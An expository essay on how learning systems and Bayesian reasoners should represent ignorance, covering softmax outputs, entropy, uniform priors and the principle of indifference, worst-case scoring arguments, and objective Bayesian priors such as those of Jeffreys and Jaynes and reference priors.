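# What a correct baseline of ignorance looks like for a learning system

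## What a uniform output says and leaves out

Machine-learning systems that choose among possible answers usually express their uncertainty as probabilities. An image classifier gives each label a number between 0 and 1, and a language model does the same for each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The numbers for one query add up to 1 and form the system's output distribution. When a system has no relevant information, people often expect a uniform distribution, which gives every answer the same probability, such as 0.25 each for four answers. The usual argument for this goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace and rests on the principle of indifference, under which outcomes that the evidence does not distinguish get equal probability.

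Statisticians and philosophers have long disputed whether an even spread represents ignorance, and the dispute has practical consequences for anyone who relies on these systems. Suppose a diagnostic program gives a patient a 50% chance of having some disease. The training data may have included thousands of similar patients, half of whom had the disease, or no similar patients. The screen shows 50% either way, but the doctor can plan around the figure only in the first case. In the second, the doctor would do better to set it aside and ask a colleague.

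### From scores to probabilities

A trained network does not produce probabilities directly. It first computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible answer. Logits can be negative, or far larger than 1, so a further step called softmax converts them. Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every number positive, and then divides each result by the sum of them all:

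$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the score of answer $k$ and $p_k$ is its probability. Equal scores give a uniform distribution. If one of two answers scores two points higher than the other, the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. A language model converts scores to probabilities over its whole vocabulary, samples the next word from them, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

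The division in softmax preserves the gaps between scores but discards their overall level. In *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that scores of 20 and 18 give 0.88 and 0.12, and so do scores of 30 and 28. They think the lost level matters because they believe a network's scores grow as it sees more examples in training. They imagine one model that has seen a question three times, with three different answers, and another that has seen it 3,000 times, with the answers falling into the same three groups. The two cases look alike after softmax.

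When the language model LLaMA-2 was asked to name a president, it gave its most likely first word a probability of only 0.377, since many names would be correct. When asked about the future of the universe, it gave a high probability to a single hypothesis, apparently the only one it had learned. Anyone who treated these probabilities as measures of reliability would trust its answer about the universe more than its answer about presidents.

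It is less clear that the level of the scores measures evidence. Adding the same constant to every score changes neither the probabilities nor the training penalty, so nothing obvious determines the level. Ma and colleagues answer that the training procedure still constrains the scores. Whether or not the level measures evidence, it cannot be recovered from the output distribution.

The requirement that the numbers add up to a fixed total is also a choice, and some forecasters have dropped it. *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps* (2026) describes a method in which forecasters rate how possible each outcome is, from 0 to 1, without rescaling the ratings. If the highest rating is below 1, they report the gap as ignorance. Two outcomes rated 0.9 each leave a gap of 0.1, while two rated 0.3 each leave a gap of 0.7. Rescaling the ratings to a fixed total would make these two forecasts identical.

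For ordinary output distributions, the standard measure of spread is entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

*How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why* (2025) explains entropy as an average degree of surprise. Less likely outcomes are more surprising, and the average weights each outcome's surprise by its probability. Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. A distribution that puts all its probability on one answer has an entropy of 0 bits, the 0.88 and 0.12 split above has about 0.53, an even split between two answers has 1, and an even split among four has 2. The uniform distribution has the highest entropy possible for a given list of answers, which is largely why it looks like the natural way to represent knowing nothing.

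A system's output can have high entropy because the system lacks information or because the process it predicts is unpredictable. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) note in their survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, that entropy describes the shape of a distribution. It measures how predictable an outcome is. Even a system with excellent information about an unpredictable process should therefore produce a high-entropy output.

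### Two coins

The simplest case has two coins, each tossed once. Careful testing has shown that one is fair. Nobody has ever tossed or examined the other, and it might be biased to any degree in either direction. What is the probability of heads for each?

For the fair coin it is 0.5. For the untested coin, write $\theta$ for its unknown chance of landing heads, and suppose that every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The probability of heads on a single toss is then the average of all those values:

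$$\int_0^1 \theta \, d\theta = \frac{1}{2}$$

An untested coin gets the same 0.5 probability of heads as a coin known to be fair, with the same entropy of 1 bit. Hüllermeier and Waegeman say that averaging over the coin's possible biases removes the difference between complete ignorance about a coin and complete certainty that it is fair. They quote the statistician Ronald Fisher, who called not knowing the chances and knowing them to be equal "two quite different states of knowledge."

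The fair coin is a case of known chance, the uncertainty that remains even when the probabilities are known (aleatoric uncertainty). More ordinary information does not reduce it. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) observes that however long someone watches a fair coin, the chance of heads on the next toss stays at 50%. The untested coin also involves ignorance, which is uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge and that more information could reduce (epistemic uncertainty). Tossing it a thousand times would give a close estimate of $\theta$, though the result of each toss would probably still be uncertain.

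Ignorance is also possible when no chance is involved. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may well answer 50-50, as they would for a coin flip, but they could look up the answer in a dictionary.

Whether uncertainty counts as known chance or as ignorance depends on how the problem is described. In another of the survey's examples, a learner sorts items into two classes using one measurement, and the classes overlap on that measurement. More data will not help within the overlap. With a second measurement, the classes no longer overlap, so what had counted as known chance turns out to have been missing information. The learner's ignorance rises for a while, though, because it now needs more data to find the boundary. Even a coin toss would be predictable to someone who knew every physical detail of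 the throw.

The coins differ in their second-order distributions, which are probability distributions over which output distribution is the right one. For a coin, this is a distribution over the possible values of $\theta$. The fair coin's distribution has all its weight at $\theta = 0.5$, and the untested coin's is flat from 0 to 1. If a trick coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails, its distribution has half its weight at 0 and half at 1. All three distributions average to 0.5, and the prediction for a single toss depends only on that average.

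Ordinary classifiers have the same limitation. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) notes that a softmax output can represent only the mean of a second-order distribution, and that many different distributions share one mean. The rest of the distribution therefore can't be recovered from the output. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) met this limit in *BayesBench* when they showed language models sequences of coin flips and asked each model for the probability that the next flip would be heads. Because each answer was a single number, they could check it against the mean of the correct second-order distribution but couldn't test whether the model had the right shape.

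The difference between the untested coin and the fair one may not matter for a single forced bet. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report that Bayesians, who represent belief with a single probability distribution and update it as evidence comes in, often argue that an agent that must act now has no use for the source of its uncertainty. But many systems can decline to answer, pass the case to a person or collect more data first, and all of these make more sense for the untested coin than for the fair one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) adds that it seems reasonable to prefer a bet on the fair coin, which is hard to justify if 0.5 fully describes the uncertainty about each coin. Defenders of single probabilities reply that their approach does distinguish the coins once there is a further toss to predict, as a later section shows.

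### Three meanings of "baseline"

"A baseline of ignorance" can mean any of three things, and people can easily switch between them without noticing.

A system's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before it sees the data in question. *Leveraged Learning* (2026) gives a small example. A learner called Werner has to discover a rule that assigns an answer, 0 or 1, to each of two questions, also labelled 0 and 1. There are four possible rules: always answer 0, always answer 1, copy the question, or reverse it. Werner doesn't know which is more likely, so each gets a probability of 1/4. This is a uniform prior over the rules.

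Another is the output that a system gives when a query supplies no usable information, even though the system itself may have had a great deal of training. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, came close to measuring this. They gave language models 50 differently worded prompts similar to "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and recorded the probabilities of heads and tails. Every model leaned towards heads. In a follow-up test they stated the coin's bias in the prompt, and models without instruction training mostly kept giving heads a probability between 60% and 80%, whatever the stated figure. These were small open models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are no guide to current systems. But the results show that a network can lean markedly towards one answer when the query gives no reason to. Gupta and colleagues call this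 lean the model's prior, which is fair if "prior" means before the model sees the flips they go on to show it. But the lean comes from training on an enormous amount of text, so it is quite unlike Werner's starting point.

In the remaining sense, a baseline is a reference for measuring what a system knows. Samanta and colleagues compute how an ideal reasoner would update after each flip if it began with every value of $\theta$ equally likely, then measure how far each model departs from those updates over 100 flips. Smaller models tended to stay too close to the middle, and larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1. Both findings are relative to the flat starting point. A reasoner that began by assuming most coins are nearly fair would update more slowly, and some of the models that stayed too close to the middle might have matched it fairly well, at least early on.

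A uniform choice for one of these does not determine the others. In Werner's case, a uniform prior over rules produces a uniform output because two of the four rules answer 1 to any given question. If the rule "always answer 1" is removed and the remaining three get 1/3 each, the prior is still uniform, but on both questions two of the three rules answer 0, so that answer gets a probability of 2/3. This preference for 0 comes entirely from which rules are on the list.

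Real networks have far more possible rules, and there the mismatch is normal. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2024) observe in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* that a uniform distribution over a learner's hypotheses will usually not give a uniform second-order distribution over its outputs. The result also differs from one query to the next. A learner meant to be neutral between hypotheses can therefore start out somewhat biased about particular cases, and more biased about some than others. A uniform output doesn't imply a uniform prior either, since an output of 0.5 is compatible with both a flat prior over $\theta$ and complete certainty that the coin is fair.

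Training widens the gap between the prior and the no-information output. Suppose a classifier begins with no preference between cats and dogs, learns from a collection of photographs that is 90% cats, and is then given a photograph too dark to make out. If new photographs come from the same source, an output near 0.9 for "cat" seems sensible, because 90% is the base rate (how often an outcome occurs overall). An output of 0.5 would ignore that rate, which the system had good reason to learn. How much knowledge an output of 0.9 shows depends on the comparison. It shows considerable knowledge relative to an even split, but no knowledge of this photograph relative to the base rate. The base rate is the comparison to use when testing whether the classifier can get any information from dark photographs.

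What makes a baseline of ignorance correct depends on which baseline is meant. A prior should arguably commit the learner to nothing the evidence doesn't support, while still letting it learn. An output on an empty query should match how often the answers turn out to be true, and perhaps also show the user how little information it is based on. A baseline for measuring a system's knowledge only has to give no credit for knowledge the system lacks. A single distribution may not be able to meet all these demands.

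There are three main positions on how to represent ignorance. Supporters of indifference hold that a system with no reason to favour any outcome over another should give them all equal probability. Objective Bayesians also want a single distribution, but they choose it by a formal rule, such as taking the one with the highest entropy among those that fit what the system knows. Others hold that no single distribution can represent ignorance and use a set of distributions instead. For the untested coin, the set includes every probability of heads from 0 to 1, while for the fair coin it includes only 0.5.

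## The case for the uniform distribution

Under the principle of indifference, someone who has no more reason to believe A than B should not believe A more than B. Novack states the principle this way in *A Defense of the Principle of Indifference*, deliberately leaving out probabilities. He counts anything that bears rationally on the question as a reason, including general considerations as well as observations. If the reasons for A and B balance, or if there are none, the two are evidentially symmetric. Anyone who rejects the principle in this form must hold that a person may lean towards A while admitting that nothing favours it over B. A colleague objected that so broad a principle is close to a tautology, and Novack fairly replied that this would not make it false.

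The better-known version requires equal probabilities. Odegard (1981), in *Ignorance and Equiprobability*, quotes the statement of it by the economist John Maynard Keynes, who named the principle in 1921. This version is stronger than Novack's. A person who suspends judgement on both A and B, or who has never thought about either, does not lean towards A, and so complies with Novack's version without having any probabilities. Equal probabilities follow only if belief must be a single probability distribution. *Ignorance and Indifference* treats equal belief as close to a platitude and attributes the principle's apparent paradox to this extra assumption.

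Defenders also disagree about when evidence is symmetric. Gallow (2023), in *Indifference to anti-Humean chances*, separates a strong version, which the philosopher Richard Pettigrew has defended, from a weaker one found in Keynes and in the philosopher Roger White. On the strong version, a person with no evidence should treat all the possibilities they recognise as symmetric. The weaker version gives symmetric possibilities equal probability, but doesn't assume that possibilities are symmetric whenever a person has no evidence. White needs this last point to answer the objection that different lists of outcomes produce conflicting uniform distributions, which a later section discusses.

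### Relabelling the outcomes

Equal probabilities can be derived from symmetry in a few lines. Suppose a system has to choose among $K$ answers, labelled 1 to $K$, and its evidence does not distinguish them. Swapping the labels 1 and 2 throughout everything the system knows then leaves its evidence exactly as it was. A rule that turns evidence into probabilities must therefore return the same distribution as before. But the swap has also exchanged the probabilities of the two answers, so the distribution stays the same only if $p_1 = p_2$. The same reasoning applies to every other pair. Since the probabilities add up to 1,

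$$p_1 = p_2 = \dots = p_K = \frac{1}{K}$$

A rule that gave answer 1 a probability of 0.7 would make the system's confidence depend on which answer happened to be listed first.

Williamson (2018), in *Justifying the principle of indifference*, states the condition more generally. Belief should be uniform if reordering the outcomes never changes the set of distributions that the evidence allows. This can hold even when there is some evidence. Someone who knows only that none of three outcomes has a chance above 0.6 should still give each outcome 1/3, because the limit applies equally to all three.

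The derivation assumes that the rule returns a single distribution. Some philosophers instead use sets of distributions, called credal sets, which can pass the same test. Relabelling doesn't change the vacuous set, which contains every distribution. For the untested coin, swapping heads with tails gives the same range from 0 to 1. Symmetry therefore isn't enough to choose between 0.5 and the whole range. A defender of the uniform distribution needs another argument, and two recent ones appeal to how bad it is to be wrong.

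### The safest report

Under log loss, a forecast's loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the forecast gave to the true answer. A uniform forecast over $K$ answers has a loss of $\ln K$ whichever answer is true. Because probabilities add up to 1, any other forecast must give at least one answer a probability below $1/K$, and if that answer is true, the loss is greater than $\ln K$. The uniform forecast therefore has the smallest worst-case loss.

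The Brier score leads to the same conclusion by a slightly longer route. It adds up the squared gaps between the report and the truth, counting the true answer as 1 and the rest as 0. If answer $k$ is true, the penalty is

$$\sum_j (p_j - t_j)^2 = 1 - 2p_k + \sum_j p_j^2$$

where $t_j$ is 1 for the true answer and 0 for the others. The worst case is the answer with the lowest probability, which can't exceed $1/K$. The sum of squares can't fall below $1/K$. The worst penalty is therefore at least $1 - 1/K$, and only the uniform report keeps it that low. With four answers this comes to 0.75. The table compares the uniform report with two that lean towards the first answer.

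| Report | Brier, first answer true | Brier, another true | Log loss, first answer true | Log loss, another true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1.61 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.12 | 1.32 | 0.36 | 2.30 |

The boldest report scores very well if the first answer, which it favours, is right. It also beats the uniform report's Brier score on average if that answer has a probability above 0.475. A forecaster who knew the probability was that high would have a reason to favour the first answer, but one who knows nothing has no such reason and would risk a penalty of 1.32 if the answer were wrong.

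Pettigrew made this the basis of an argument in his 2016 book *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*. *Précis of Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (Pettigrew, 2018) starts from the claim that accuracy is all that makes a degree of belief good from a point of view concerned only with truth. A degree of belief is more accurate the closer it is to 1 for a truth and to 0 for a falsehood, and Pettigrew measures closeness by squared distance, as the Brier score does. He then adds a rule called maximin, which selects the option whose worst possible result is best. When there is no evidence, maximin selects equal degrees of belief. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the Brier score. Williamson's reconstruction of the proof requires only that the measure treat all outcomes alike and that no other distribution do at least as well as the uniform one in every case.

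Williamson's own argument assumes less about belief. He does not take for granted that degrees of belief add up to 1, and he considers a person who doesn't yet know what decisions those beliefs will feed into. How much loss should this person anticipate from believing a true proposition $F$ to degree $B(F)$? He lays down four conditions. Full belief in a truth costs nothing, and the cost rises as belief falls. It depends only on the degree of belief in $F$ itself. When two questions are independent, their losses add up. Belief in two independent truths together is the product of the separate beliefs, and logarithms turn products into sums, so the conditions leave only

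$$L(F, B) = -k \log B(F)$$

for some positive constant $k$.

Williamson calculates an overall expected loss by averaging the losses on individual propositions using the actual chances. The person knows only that these chances lie in a set determined by the evidence, so Williamson asks which beliefs minimise the expected loss under the least favourable chances in that set. Jürgen Landes and Williamson had already shown that the answer is the distribution in the set with the highest entropy, using a generalised form of entropy that also covers groups of outcomes. The best beliefs are therefore probabilities, though Williamson didn't assume they would be. The uniform distribution has the highest entropy of all, so it is the best choice whenever the evidence allows it.

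The argument for the uniform distribution also covers cases where the evidence is lopsided. Suppose the evidence shows only that the first of three outcomes has a chance between 0.3 and 0.9. To keep the arithmetic short, we score only single outcomes, not groups. The uniform report has an expected loss of $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, whatever the chances are. A report of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, taken from the middle of the range, has an expected loss of 1.28 if the true chance is 0.3. The evidence also allows all three chances to be equal, and if they are, every uneven report has an expected loss above 1.10.

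Yet reporting the middle of the range does better whenever the first outcome's chance is above about 0.47, which is true for nearly three-quarters of the range. Someone could accept that symmetric evidence calls for equal probabilities and still think 1/3 is an odd thing to believe here, because the number comes from guarding against one end of the range, which the evidence gives no reason to expect.

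### Adding outcomes

Wilcox (2019), in *An Argument for the Principle of Indifference*, argues directly against the vacuous set, which he calls the wide interval view. He imagines two urns. Every ball in the first is either black or white, while balls in the second may be any of ten colours, including black. The proportions are unknown, so each urn might hold balls of a single colour. Someone draws a ball from each. Wilcox thinks we should be less confident that the second ball is black than that the first is. If drawing a black ball won a million dollars, the sensible choice would presumably be the first urn.

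The principle of indifference gives black a probability of 1/2 in the first urn and 1/10 in the second. The vacuous set gives it the whole range from 0 to 1 in both, so the second urn's eight extra colours make no difference. Wilcox's main opponent, the philosopher Mark Kaplan, holds that someone with no reason to rate black above white has no reason to give either colour any particular value. Comparing the two urns makes this view harder to accept, though it sounds reasonable for one urn alone.

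One reply is to drop 0 and 1 from the range, so that every distribution in the set can make black less probable for the second ball than for the first. Wilcox answers that his intuition is that any particular colour for the second ball should be less credible than either colour for the first. Some distribution in the set gives black 0.1 for the first ball. If it gives black less than 0.1 for the second, the other nine colours share more than 0.9, so at least one of them must get more than 0.1 and be more probable for the second ball than black is for the first.

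The argument works against the vacuous set but doesn't rule out smaller ones. For example, a credal set could give each colour of the first ball a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and each colour of the second a probability between 0.02 and 0.25. This respects the intuition about every colour without settling on 1/2 and 1/10. Wilcox tries to get from "less confident" to exact equality by arguing that only the number of outcomes matters once irrelevant details such as the shape of the objects are removed, and that having the same evidence about each outcome calls for the same attitude to each. But giving every colour of the second ball the range 0.02 to 0.25 also means taking the same attitude to each.

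The intuition may also come from background knowledge rather than ignorance. Most people know a little about how urns get filled, and might expect someone with ten permitted colours to use several of them. Wilcox replies that the intuition remains even if we stipulate that we have no such knowledge. Perhaps it does, but it is hard to be sure that anyone can set that knowledge aside. He accepts that the intuition is incompatible with the vacuous set, which makes the argument look circular to a committed opponent, but says it can persuade people who are undecided, as he once was. He also limits his conclusion to finite cases with a uniquely correct partition (a partition is a list of outcomes of which exactly one must be true).

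### From a safe report to a state of belief

Wilcox's argument is about what a person should believe. The worst-case arguments establish which report is safest, and inferring the correct state of belief from that requires further assumptions.

One objection to maximin concerns its aversion to risk. Pettigrew gives the example of a bet that pays £1 billion if the sun rises tomorrow and costs £1 if it doesn't. A strict follower of maximin refuses the bet, because losing £1 is worse than losing nothing. Pettigrew calls this "an extreme sort of risk aversion", and he defends the principle of indifference more hesitantly than the other laws in his book. *Laws of Credence and Laws of Choice* (2017) singles out his argument for the principle when examining how much his conclusions depend on the choice of decision rule.

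Less cautious attitudes to risk can also require the uniform distribution. Pettigrew (2025), in *Lecture 2*, considers a person who scores each option by a weighted sum of its best, middle and worst results. With three possible colours, this person must spread probability evenly if the weights fall anywhere between a third on each result and all the weight on the worst. Only risk-seeking people can do otherwise. For example, someone who puts a weight of 0.9 on the best result and 0.05 on each of the others may give 90% to one colour and 5% to each of the other two. But a sceptic may not see equal weights as neutral, since averaging the results for three colours with equal weights already amounts to spreading probability evenly over them.

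Pettigrew now regards the risk-seeker as rational. *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (Pettigrew, 2022) permits a uniform prior but no longer requires it. Myrvold had objected in *Learning is a Risky Business* (2017) that the earlier argument led to beliefs that rule out learning from experience. A section below covers this problem.

There is a good objection to the risk-seeker that doesn't rely on maximin. Suppose a forecaster facing four answers has no reason to favour any of them, draws one by lot and gives it 0.7. Whichever answer is true, the lot picks it a quarter of the time. The expected Brier score is therefore

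$$\frac{0.12 + 3 \times 1.32}{4} = 1.02$$

compared with 0.75 for the uniform report. The forecaster does worse on average in every possible case. Pettigrew accepts the general result that choosing at random between permissible beliefs is always inferior to some fixed alternative. His risk-seeker escapes it by simply having a favourite instead of drawing lots. But then the risk-seeker leans towards a colour that nothing supports, which is what Novack's principle forbids. If that lean is irrational, the reason lies in the symmetry of the evidence and has little to do with worst cases.

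The choice of scoring rule matters as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* reports an objection by the philosopher Graham Oddie about the number of stars on Suriname's flag, which has one. Oddie thinks that someone who is certain there are two is closer to the truth than someone split evenly between two and three, yet the Brier score penalises the certain person more. The ranked probability score, which weather forecasters use, gives credit for near misses. If the possible answers are one, two and three stars, it adds the squared error on whether there is one star to the squared error on whether there are at most two.

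An even spread gives these questions probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, and its penalty is about 0.56 if the answer is one or three stars. A report that puts half the probability on one star, half on three and none on two gives both questions 1/2, and its penalty is 0.5 whatever the answer. The safest report under this rule therefore excludes two stars, which hardly anyone would call ignorance. Pettigrew and Williamson avoid such results by requiring that reshuffling the outcomes make no difference to the score. The requirement is sensible when the outcomes have no natural order, but it means that the even spread they arrive at comes partly from the choice of score.

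The arguments also depend on a given list of outcomes. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a person wonders whether someone called Kingdon is liberal, centrist or conservative, and then discovers that there are three kinds of liberal. The uniform distribution gives "liberal" a probability of 1/3 on the original list, but gives the three kinds of liberal a combined probability of 3/5 on the new list of five, although the person has learned nothing about Kingdon. Pettigrew suggests that anyone whose list changes like this should choose a new prior over the new list and then update it on all the evidence gathered so far.

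Williamson doubts that his argument shows what a person ought to believe on the evidence. The same mathematics works if "inaccuracy" replaces "loss", which would give a purely epistemic case for the uniform distribution. He prefers the practical reading because the epistemic one conflicts with evidentialism, which he defines as the view that beliefs are epistemically rational if and only if they are compatible with the evidence. When there is no evidence, every distribution is compatible with it, even one that gives an open possibility a probability of 0. A demand for equal probabilities therefore goes beyond the evidence, and he thinks only practical aims, such as avoiding needless loss, can justify it. Williamson rejects the reply that only the uniform distribution is compatible with having no evidence, because it has the absurd implication that someone who fully believed the truth would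 be at odds with the evidence.

Pettigrew instead takes evidentialism to be the view that a degree of belief should match the support the evidence gives. Evidentialism in this sense might justify equal probabilities without appealing to risk, if having no evidence supports every outcome equally. Kaplan would say that having no evidence gives no outcome any definite degree of support. Neither worst-case argument can settle this disagreement, because a uniform report is equally safe either way.

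Williamson illustrates the practical reading with a cancer patient. The patient knows that her chance of survival is 0.8 if she has a certain genetic profile, and that she has a 0.7 chance of having it. She knows nothing about survival without the profile, so her evidence is compatible with any overall chance from 0.56 to 0.86. Williamson assumes that confidence improves the odds, which gives the patient a good reason to believe a figure near the top of the range. Her doctor has no such reason and, if the worst-case argument is sound, should settle near 0.71. That value has the highest entropy and corresponds to a 50-50 chance of survival without the profile.

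## Objective Bayesian rules for choosing a prior

Dividing probability equally works when there is a list of outcomes, but many unknown quantities can take any value in a range, so they have no such list. Suppose we know only that the side of a cube is between 3 and 5 cm, and we want the probability that it is under 4 cm.

Suppose a label gives the side of a cube only as between 3 and 5 cm. Spreading probability evenly over the side gives a 0.50 probability that it is under 4 cm. But the volume must then be between 27 and 125 cubic centimetres, and a side under 4 cm means a volume under 64. Spreading probability evenly over the volume gives (64 − 27)/(125 − 27), or about 0.38, and spreading it evenly over the surface area gives about 0.44. Nothing on the label favours any of these three calculations.

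The conflict comes from the way densities change with scale. A probability density gives the probability per unit of a quantity, so under a flat density every millimetre of side carries the same probability. A millimetre near 5 cm adds far more volume than a millimetre near 3 cm, so there the same probability has to cover more cubic centimetres. In general, if $\phi$ is another way of measuring $\theta$, the densities are related by

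$$p(\phi) = p(\theta)\left|\frac{d\theta}{d\phi}\right|$$

If the density over a cube's side $L$ is flat, the density over its volume $V$ is proportional to $V^{-2/3}$, which is nearly three times as high at $V = 27$ as at $V = 125$. A density that is flat over $\theta$ is also flat over $\phi$ only when $d\theta/d\phi$ is constant, as it is when converting centimetres to inches. Anyone who uses a flat density to represent ignorance therefore has to choose which scale it is flat on.

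Objective Bayesians look for a rule that determines the prior, so that two people who measure the same thing on different scales end up with the same probabilities. The best-known rules come from the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, the physicist Edwin Jaynes, and the statisticians José Bernardo and James Berger.

### Jeffreys's prior

Jeffreys's rule, which he published in 1946, starts from the data that someone might collect. Let $p(x \mid \theta)$ be the probability of observing $x$ if the true value is $\theta$. The Fisher information is

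$$i(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial^2}{\partial\theta^2} \log p(x \mid \theta)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the possible data. It measures how well the data can be expected to separate $\theta$ from values close to it. Jeffreys makes the prior density proportional to its square root:

$$\pi(\theta) \propto \sqrt{i(\theta)}$$

Switching from $\theta$ to $\phi$ multiplies the information by $(d\theta/d\phi)^2$, so it multiplies the square root by $|d\theta/d\phi|$, the same factor by which densities change. Two people who apply the rule, one to the side of a cube and the other to its volume, will therefore agree if they have the same data in mind.

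For a coin with chance $\theta$ of heads, the information in one toss is $1/[\theta(1-\theta)]$, which is 4 for a fair coin and about 21 at $\theta = 0.05$. Telling a coin with $\theta = 0.01$ from one with $\theta = 0.02$ takes several hundred tosses, while telling 0.50 from 0.51 takes around ten thousand. Jeffreys's prior is therefore U-shaped, with more weight near 0 and 1:

$$\pi(\theta) \propto \theta^{-1/2}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}$$

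In their review, *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, Kass and Wasserman (1996) explain that Jeffreys's prior is flat on a scale where data measure a quantity with roughly the same precision everywhere. For the coin, that scale is $\arcsin\sqrt{\theta}$. On this scale, the interval from 0 to 0.05 is as long as the interval from 0.50 to about 0.72, so the prior gives both intervals equal probability.

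The rule gives no probability for the cube until someone decides how to measure it. If we plan to use a ruler whose typical error is the same at every length, the prior is flat over the side, and the probability of a side under 4 cm is 0.50. If the typical error is a fixed percentage of the length, the density is proportional to $1/L$ and the probability is 0.56. If we plan to sink the cube in water and measure the overflow, with the same typical error at every volume, the probability is 0.38 again. The result now depends on the choice of instrument rather than the choice of scale. It seems odd that planning to use a ruler instead of measuring overflow should raise the probability that an unopened box holds a small cube.

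Jeffreys did not always follow his own rule. For bell-curve data with an unknown mean and an unknown standard deviation $\sigma$, the rule gives a density proportional to $1/\sigma^2$. Kass and Wasserman explain that he rejected this because, when extended to several means, it would leave no more uncertainty about each of ten means estimated from 30 observations than about a single mean estimated from 30. He instead treated the mean and $\sigma$ separately, which gives $1/\sigma$. This was sensible, but he was judging the prior by its results rather than deriving it from the idea of ignorance.

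### Equivalent problems and maximum entropy

In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) wanted to derive the prior from a state of ignorance. He required that two people with the same prior information assign the same prior probabilities. He then looked for changes that turn a problem into an equivalent one, since the prior must be the same function before and after. Mathematicians call a family of such changes a transformation group.

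One of his examples has two observers estimating the rate at which random events occur. Their watches run at different speeds, so a rate that one observer records as $\lambda$ is $q\lambda$ for the other. Neither knows anything about the time scale of the process. Since they are equally ignorant, they should use the same density $f$, but the two densities must also describe the same rate. This requires

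$$f(\lambda) = q\,f(q\lambda)$$

for every $q$, and only a density proportional to $1/\lambda$ satisfies it. Every doubling of the rate then gets the same probability, so a rate between 1 and 2 is as probable as one between 10 and 20.

The same argument would give the cube a density proportional to $1/L$ and a probability of 0.56, whether the calculation uses side, area or volume. Whether the argument applies is less clear, because the label states the size in centimetres and a cube twice as large would no longer match the label. Jaynes accepts that nobody is completely ignorant of scale, but holds that the reasoning still works within whatever range a person is ignorant about. The philosopher John Norton has criticised this use of invariance, and a later section considers his argument and a related puzzle about wine and water.

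For an unknown chance of success, Jaynes imagines a large population whose members hold different beliefs because they read different newspapers. Everyone receives the same new piece of evidence and updates by Bayes' theorem, which multiplies each person's odds of success by the same factor. Jaynes defines complete ignorance as a spread of beliefs that looks the same afterwards. Multiplying the odds by a constant moves everyone the same distance along a scale of log odds, so the spread has to be flat on that scale. Converting back to $\theta$ gives

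$$\pi(\theta) \propto \frac{1}{\theta(1-\theta)}$$

Statisticians call this Haldane's prior, after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. Jaynes then treats the population's spread of beliefs as the prior of a single statistician. He offers little argument for this step, and it is unusual to model one person who knows nothing as a group of people who permanently disagree.

When a person does have some information, Jaynes recommends maximising entropy. If the information is the average value $F$ of some function $f(x)$, the solution is

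$$p_i = \frac{e^{\lambda f(x_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda f(x_j)}}$$

with $\lambda$ chosen to make the average come out at $F$. Suppose the only fact about a die is that its average score is 4.5, where a fair die would have 3.5. The probabilities of the six faces are then about 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.17, 0.24 and 0.35. Jaynes's rationale is that any other distribution with the same average would be less spread out than the evidence requires, and so would include an assumption that the evidence doesn't support.

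For a continuous quantity, entropy has to be measured relative to some base density $m(x)$:

$$H = -\int p(x) \log\frac{p(x)}{m(x)}\,dx$$

With no information beyond the range, the highest-entropy distribution is $m(x)$. Maximum entropy therefore can't be used to choose between side and volume for the cube, because it returns whichever density was put in. Kass and Wasserman call this rather circular. Jaynes answers by taking $m(x)$ from a transformation group, so his solution for continuous quantities is only as good as the argument from equivalent problems.

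### Reference priors

Bernardo took a different approach in 1979. If ignorance means having much to learn, the prior should be the one under which a person expects to learn the most from the data. The expected gain is

$$I = \int p(x) \int \pi(\theta \mid x) \log\frac{\pi(\theta \mid x)}{\pi(\theta)}\,d\theta\,dx$$

where $\pi(\theta \mid x)$ is the posterior, the distribution after seeing $x$. The inner integral measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior, and the outer one averages this over the possible data. Someone who is already nearly sure of $\theta$ can expect to gain little.

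Taken literally, the idea gives a strange result for a coin. A single toss has an expected gain of 0.28 bits under a flat prior and 0.44 under Jeffreys's prior. The largest possible gain is 1 bit, and it requires complete certainty that the coin has either two heads or two tails, because then one toss settles the matter. Few people would call that ignorance. Bernardo avoids it by imagining $k$ repetitions of the whole experiment and letting $k$ grow without limit. For a single well-behaved unknown and large $k$, the gain is approximately

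$$\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{k}{2\pi e} + \int \pi(\theta)\log\frac{\sqrt{i(\theta)}}{\pi(\theta)}\,d\theta$$

(the $\pi$ in the first term is the number 3.14). Only the second term depends on the prior, and it is largest when the prior is proportional to $\sqrt{i(\theta)}$. Bernardo's method therefore gives Jeffreys's prior. *The Formal Definition of Reference Priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2009) made the definition rigorous and extended it to models where the approximation fails. It also proved that the result is the same on every scale and, for independent observations, at every sample size.

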